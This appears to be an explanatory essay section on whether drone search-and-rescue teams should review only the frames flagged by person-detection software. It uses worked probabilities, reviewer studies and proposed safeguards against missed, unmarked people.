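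When rescuers find the missing person in a photograph that the software flagged, the search ends, and nobody needs to know how the software did on the other photographs. When the flagged photographs show nobody, the search may also end, but the team doesn't learn whether the person was in an unflagged photograph or in none. Reports of rescues therefore include the software's successes but not the total number of searches in which the missing person was photographed.

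Reports of successful searches don't show how often a program misses a person who is visible in the photographs. If two programs each process photographs from 100 searches in which the missing person is visible, and one flags the person in 90 searches and the other in 50, both will produce plenty of true stories about lives saved. The first program's 10 failures and the second's 50 will look like searches in which the drone flew over the wrong valley.

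The proportion of visible people that the software flags matters to a team deciding what to do when reviewers find no one in the flagged photographs. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the drone photographed the missing person clearly enough for someone to recognise them, and that reviewers never overlook a person in a flagged photograph. If the software flags 90% of such people, there is still a 13% chance that the person is visible in the unflagged photographs. If it flags 50%, the chance is 43%. In the second case, searching the unflagged photographs might well be a better use of time than another flight, but the team can't tell from a record of successful rescues which case it is in.

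To document a miss, someone has to find the person by other means and then check the photographs of that place. This may be difficult even if the team kept every photograph. Some of the Wu-Murad images had no location data, and a person who could walk may have been somewhere else when the drone passed over. A rescue team that has just found a person may have little reason to spend hours on old photographs.

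Niedzielski and colleagues mention a book by Robinson, who used microbiology software to detect people in aerial images, but only after the fact. A check like this could show how often software fails to flag a clearly visible person, if someone also examines the photographs it did not flag.

A search team could estimate this more easily from its own members, who often appear in the photographs, without waiting for missing people to be found. It could look through a sample of all its images, count the searchers and see how many the software detected. The result would probably overstate how well the software detects missing people, since searchers are usually upright and often brightly dressed. If the software missed many searchers, it would probably miss an even larger share of people lying injured under trees.

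## What follows for rescuers reviewing flagged drone frames

How much a rescue team loses by reviewing only flagged frames depends mostly on how many unflagged frames it would otherwise have had time to review.

### Reviewing only the flagged frames

Suppose a drone brings back 1,000 frames and the missing person is visible in exactly one of them. The software flags 80% of the people and 2% of the empty frames, which comes to about 21 frames. A reviewer spends one minute on each frame. She finds 95% of the people in flagged frames and 80% of the people in unflagged frames, and she would also find 80% if she had no software. (All these figures are invented.)

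The table shows her chance of finding the person, and repeats the calculation for software that flags only 50% of people.

| What the reviewer does | Time | Software flags 80% of people | Software flags 50% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at flagged frames | About 20 minutes | 76% | 47.5% |
| Ignores the software and stops after four hours | 4 hours | 19% | 19% |
| Looks at flagged frames, then at others until four hours are up | 4 hours | 80% | 56% |
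| Ignores the software and looks at every frame | Almost 17 hours | 80% | 80% |
| Looks at flagged frames, then at all the others | Almost 17 hours | 92% | 87.5% |

With only four hours available, reviewing only the flagged frames is far better than working through all the frames in order. It would still be slightly better even if the software flagged just over a fifth of people. With 17 hours, it would beat a full search only if the software flagged more than 84% of people.

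Stopping after 20 minutes with hours to spare is a serious mistake. If the software flags half of the people, using the other three hours and 40 minutes to check unflagged frames raises the chance of success from 47.5% to about 56%. The gain would be smaller if the people the software missed were also hard for the reviewer to see. If she spotted only 40% of those in the frames she checked, the chance of success would be 52%.

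The team should probably have a second person check the flagged frames before starting on the unflagged ones. With the better software, a second look at the 21 flagged frames would add almost 4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for looking at 21 unflagged frames. This assumes the second person doesn't overlook the target for the same reason as the first.

### How realistic the example is

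The example overstates how well the reviewer performs. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) cites an estimate that the average person finds about 68% of the people in aerial search images and takes 33 seconds per image. That estimate applies to reviewing fewer than about 200 images, and performance drops as people tire.

Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020), in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, got a similar result. Without software, their reviewers found 66% of the people in the images, at about 30 seconds per image. With software that marked about 90% of the people, they found 72%, so they found at most about 80% of the marked people, well below the 95% in the example.

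These lower rates don't change the conclusion. Suppose reviewers spend 30 seconds on each frame and find 80% of flagged people and 66% of unflagged people. With software that flags 80% of people, they have a 64% chance of finding the person in about ten minutes. Without software, they have a 32% chance after four hours. If the software flags only half of people, their chance with it is 40%, which is still higher than 32%.

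Both figures for the software's sensitivity are plausible. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports that, in three field searches, a detector found everyone in the images with the finest ground resolution but only 51–71% of people in somewhat coarser ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors on mountain imagery from places not included in the detectors' training data. A standard detector found 45–53% of people, and adding a second model to check its suggestions raised this to 54–62%.

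The assumption about false flags looks much too optimistic. Even with the second model, the system at its stricter setting made 0.64 false detections per frame. If those were scattered at random, they would fall on nearly half of all frames, and a reviewer would need about eight hours to look at the frames with a detection. In four hours she would have a 26% chance of finding the person, hardly better than the 19% she would have without software. (In practice, false detections may cluster in fewer frames, and she could start with those the software rated most suspicious.)

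*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that look for whatever the user describes in words. On 4,400 images with no person in them, and at the same threshold, one detector reported a person in none of the images, another in 27%, a third in 43%, and a fourth in all of them. Using the fourth as a filter would save rescuers no time, because they would still have to review every image.

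### When filtering is worth it

The best argument for filtering is that the realistic alternative is often an incomplete search by tired people. The Conversation's *Why drones and AI can't quickly find missing flood victims, yet* (2025) reports that ten short flights can produce over 8,000 images, which would take one person more than 22 hours to review at ten seconds each. Software typically scans an image in less than a second. If the missing person is injured or cold, a 48% chance of finding them today may be better than an 80% chance of finding them the day after tomorrow.

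Software can also find people whom reviewers tend to miss. In the experiment by Gotovac and colleagues, only 12% of reviewers working without software found one person in an open field whose black or white clothes blended into the shadows and stones. The software detected that person easily.

Accounts of successful rescues are weaker evidence. After rescuers in the Italian Alps found a missing hiker, DroneXL (2025) reported that software had analysed thousands of frames in hours and that manual review would have taken months. The search involved about 2,600 frames, which one reviewer could check in about 43 hours at one minute per frame. The software was much faster, but a handful of volunteers could have looked at every frame in a day or two.

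A low threshold makes filtering safer if false flags are quick to check. DroneXL (2026) describes a rescue in New South Wales in which software flagged a shape that it scored as only modestly likely to be a person, and a pilot flew over to check. Suppose that a lower threshold raised the share of people flagged from 50% to 70%, and the share of empty frames flagged from 2% to 10%. The reviewer would have about 80 more frames to check, which would take her about 80 minutes, and her chance of finding the person would rise from 47.5% to 66.5%. Spending that time on randomly chosen unflagged frames instead would add only about 3 percentage points.

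Better still, the software could rank all the frames, so that the reviewer starts with the most suspicious and continues for as long as she has time. No fixed cut-off would then exclude frames from review. Frames near the bottom might be in little better than random order, but she would be no worse off than in an ordinary manual search.

Filtering fails when the flagged frames are hardly more likely than the others to show the person. This can happen when the software flags too many empty frames or can't detect the person in the search conditions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) darkened aerial photographs to imitate dim dusk light, and three detectors found nobody in them. In 300 real night-time images, detectors found two of 759 people. By contrast, simulated rain reduced the detectors' sensitivity by at most 11% on one of the two image sets.

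Clothing and movement can matter as much as light. In field footage from 117 metres up, the standard detector that Venkat and Anjali tested had a walking person among its 16 strongest detections in up to 92% of frames. For a motionless person in earth tones, the detectors' figure was 0 to 7.5%. The footage came from one site, so these percentages may not apply elsewhere, but a missing person who has collapsed is likely to resemble the motionless person more than the walking one.

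When the software can't detect the person, the list of flagged frames may be empty or contain only rocks, and the team can't tell from it that the software has failed. The team should therefore check the unflagged frames soonest when it has reason to expect poor detection, such as low light or a description of dull clothing. But if dense trees hide the person completely, more time on the same photographs won't help, and the team needs another sensor or a search on foot.

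### Looking at every frame with the marks showing

Gotovac and colleagues compared reviewers with and without marks on realistic drone photographs. Their experiment is therefore the closest available test of whether marks make a reviewer who looks at every frame less likely to find an unmarked person.

The researchers staged searches in the rocky terrain of Herzegovina, with people posing as missing hikers, children or hunters. Each of the 48 participants reviewed four searches of about 50 images, two with the software's marks and two without. Marks raised the share of people found from 66% to 72% and cut the time per search by about a quarter. Participants also made more false reports with marks. Of the places they tagged, 46% contained a person, compared with 53% without marks.

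But when the software missed one person, only 19% of participants who had its marks found that person, compared with 44% of those without marks. Participants with marks were also much less likely to find a second person the software had missed. Gotovac and colleagues think participants concentrated on the marked places and neglected the rest of the image.

This supports the worry about unmarked people, but the 25-point difference is probably an overestimate. About 24 participants would have seen each search in each condition, so the difference amounts to roughly six participants. The researchers also singled out this example because participants with marks did so badly on it, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The same photograph contained another person, whom the software had marked, and participants often found only one of two people in an image, perhaps because they assumed there was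 only one. In a real search for one person, finding the marked one would have been enough.

Results for whole searches show the same pattern. In the search where the software did worst, participants found 63% of the people with the help of marks, compared with 76% without them. In another, where the software missed only one person, they found 72% with marks and 54% without. Marks therefore seem to help if the software is good enough and hurt otherwise, which fits the earlier break-even calculation. But there were only four searches, so differences between participants may explain some of this.

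### How drone searches compare with the other experiments

Because people are hard to see from the air, marks on drone frames are more likely to make reviewers miss someone who is unmarked. In the letter experiments, marks clearly led people to miss unmarked targets only when the targets were hard to spot. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked online workers to find a person in each of several thousand aerial images. The workers had unlimited time, could use a magnifier and knew that every image contained someone, but they still did worse as the camera's distance increased from 10 to 90 metres and as more of the person was hidden.

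When the software fails to mark a person, the detection rate has less room to fall if that person was already very hard to spot. If only 12% of reviewers would find someone without software, the missing mark can lower that figure by at most 12 percentage points. The danger is greatest for people who are moderately hard to spot, whom a patient reviewer would probably notice but a hurried one might not.

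False marks make a missing mark weaker evidence that a frame is empty. If software marks 80% of people and 2% of empty frames, an unmarked frame is only about a fifth as likely to show the person as an average frame, so reviewers have good reason to hurry past it. If it marks 50% of people and 43% of empty frames, an unmarked frame is almost 90% as likely to show the person as an average one. But reviewers who notice how often the software is wrong should rely less on missing marks.

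However, each false mark takes time to dismiss. The worst detector in the under-canopy tests put about 21 false marks on each image. At two seconds per mark, a reviewer would spend 42 seconds of her minute dismissing them. More false marks also seemed to make the Pittsburgh radiologist miss more abnormalities elsewhere. Many false marks therefore probably make a loss less likely on unmarked frames and more likely on marked ones.

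Time pressure also makes reviewers more likely to miss an unmarked person, though a rescuer has more freedom than a baggage screener to pause on a difficult frame, zoom in, or come back to it later. The Croatian mountain rescue service collects over 2,000 images on each day of a search, and its reviewers take between 5 and 45 seconds per image. In the experiment by Gotovac and colleagues, participants without marks spent up to three times as long on some of the images where participants with marks did worst. If marks save time because people skip the unmarked parts of the image, some of the time saved is time they could have spent finding an unmarked person.

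Overlapping frames usually help, because they give the software several chances to mark the same person. But if the software never marks the person, a little overlap may not shrink the gap between reviewers who see its marks and those who work without them. Suppose each group has the same chance of finding the person in each frame as it had of finding the missed person in the Croatian experiment, and that these chances are independent. In two frames, 34% of reviewers with marks would find the person, compared with 69% of those without, so the gap grows from 25 to 35 points. In 12 frames, the figures would be 92% and almost 100%. Real chances are not independent, so even heavy overlap gives less protection than this.

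Reviewers are more likely to miss clues that the software isn't designed to detect. A person detector may not mark a rucksack beside a stream, just as the baggage software did not mark knives, and screeners missed more knives when a frame marked a harmless object in the same bag. This could happen more often in drone searches, because some person detectors put false marks on a quarter of images or more, whereas false frames appear on perhaps 7–20% of bags. Software that detects odd colours, such as a program by two British mountain rescuers described by DroneXL (2024), could find some of these clues, but running it alongside a person detector would add more false marks.

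A ground team may still find someone the reviewer missed in a drone frame, whereas a baggage screener who clears a bag usually gets no second chance to find a bomb in it. But the team has to search the area where the person is. Croatian rescuers go back to zones that they may not have searched reliably the first time, so they need to know which zones those are. If the drone review makes a zone look better searched than it was, they might not go back to it.

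### Safeguards

None of the following safeguards has been well tested in drone searches. Some have evidence from other kinds of images, while others are only proposals.

**Searching before the marks appear (tested on mammograms, not drone frames).** In the student experiments with mammograms, delaying the marks reduced misses when a mark was in the wrong place, but did not clearly reduce them when an image had no marks. Delaying the marks would be most useful on frames where the software has marked a rock or a tree stump. The reviewer could look at each flagged frame without the box, then switch the box on. This would add a few minutes for 21 frames, but doing it for all 1,000 would mean a full manual search, and the software would no longer save any time. Warning reviewers about the software's errors would take even less time, but in the student experiments even a strong warning did not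 clearly help with unmarked images.

**A second reviewer without marks (tested elsewhere).** In mammography, double reading finds more cancers than single reading, and some screening programmes hide the software's results from the first readers. If reviewers had the same chances of finding an unmarked person as in the Croatian example, and those chances were independent, at least one of two reviewers who both saw the marks would find the person 34% of the time. If only one of the two saw the marks, this would rise to 55%.

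Reviewing time is limited, so a team should usually look at every frame once before checking any unflagged frame twice. In the 1,000-frame example, if an unflagged frame contains a person, the first reviewer to check it has an 80% chance of finding them. The chance that the first reviewer misses the person and a second one finds them is at most 16%.

Checking a sample of unflagged frames has only been proposed for drone searches. In the Spanish screening trial, people read every discarded mammogram, but a small sample is a poor way to find one missing person. If the software flags a person half the time, checking 50 of the 980 unflagged frames would raise the chance of finding the person by only 2 percentage points. The team would do better to choose frames from places where the person is likely to be, or where shade makes the software likely to miss them.

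A team also learns little about how often the software misses people from a sample that contains nobody. Airports deal with this by inserting images of simulated threats into baggage X-rays. A rescue team could similarly ask ten volunteers in dull clothes to lie down in the search area, photograph them, and count how many the software flags. If it flagged eight, its true detection rate for people like them could be from about 44% to 97%, so the test couldn't distinguish good software from mediocre. But if it flagged none, the rate would almost certainly be below about 31%, and the team would know not to trust an empty short list. Such a test could reveal the kind of failure in poor light that *AegisBench* found.

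**Recording unflagged frames as unreviewed (only proposed).** Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the software leaves a frame unflagged both when it is empty and when it contains a person the software can't detect. Calling the frame "clear" may also make reviewers miss more people, just as "Cancer Absent" messages seem to have increased misses in the Warwick experiments.

The label matters most to whoever decides where to search next. Suppose the search manager believes there is a 40% chance that the missing person is in a certain zone, and that anyone there would be visible in the drone frames. Nobody is found. If the manager reads in the record that people reviewed every frame, with an 80% chance of finding someone, the chance that the person is in the zone falls to 12%. If they actually looked only at the frames flagged by software that detects half of people, it should fall only to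 26%. A manager who acts on the lower figure might send the ground team elsewhere. Keeping an accurate record takes almost no time, and it lets the team return to the unflagged frames when other leads run out.
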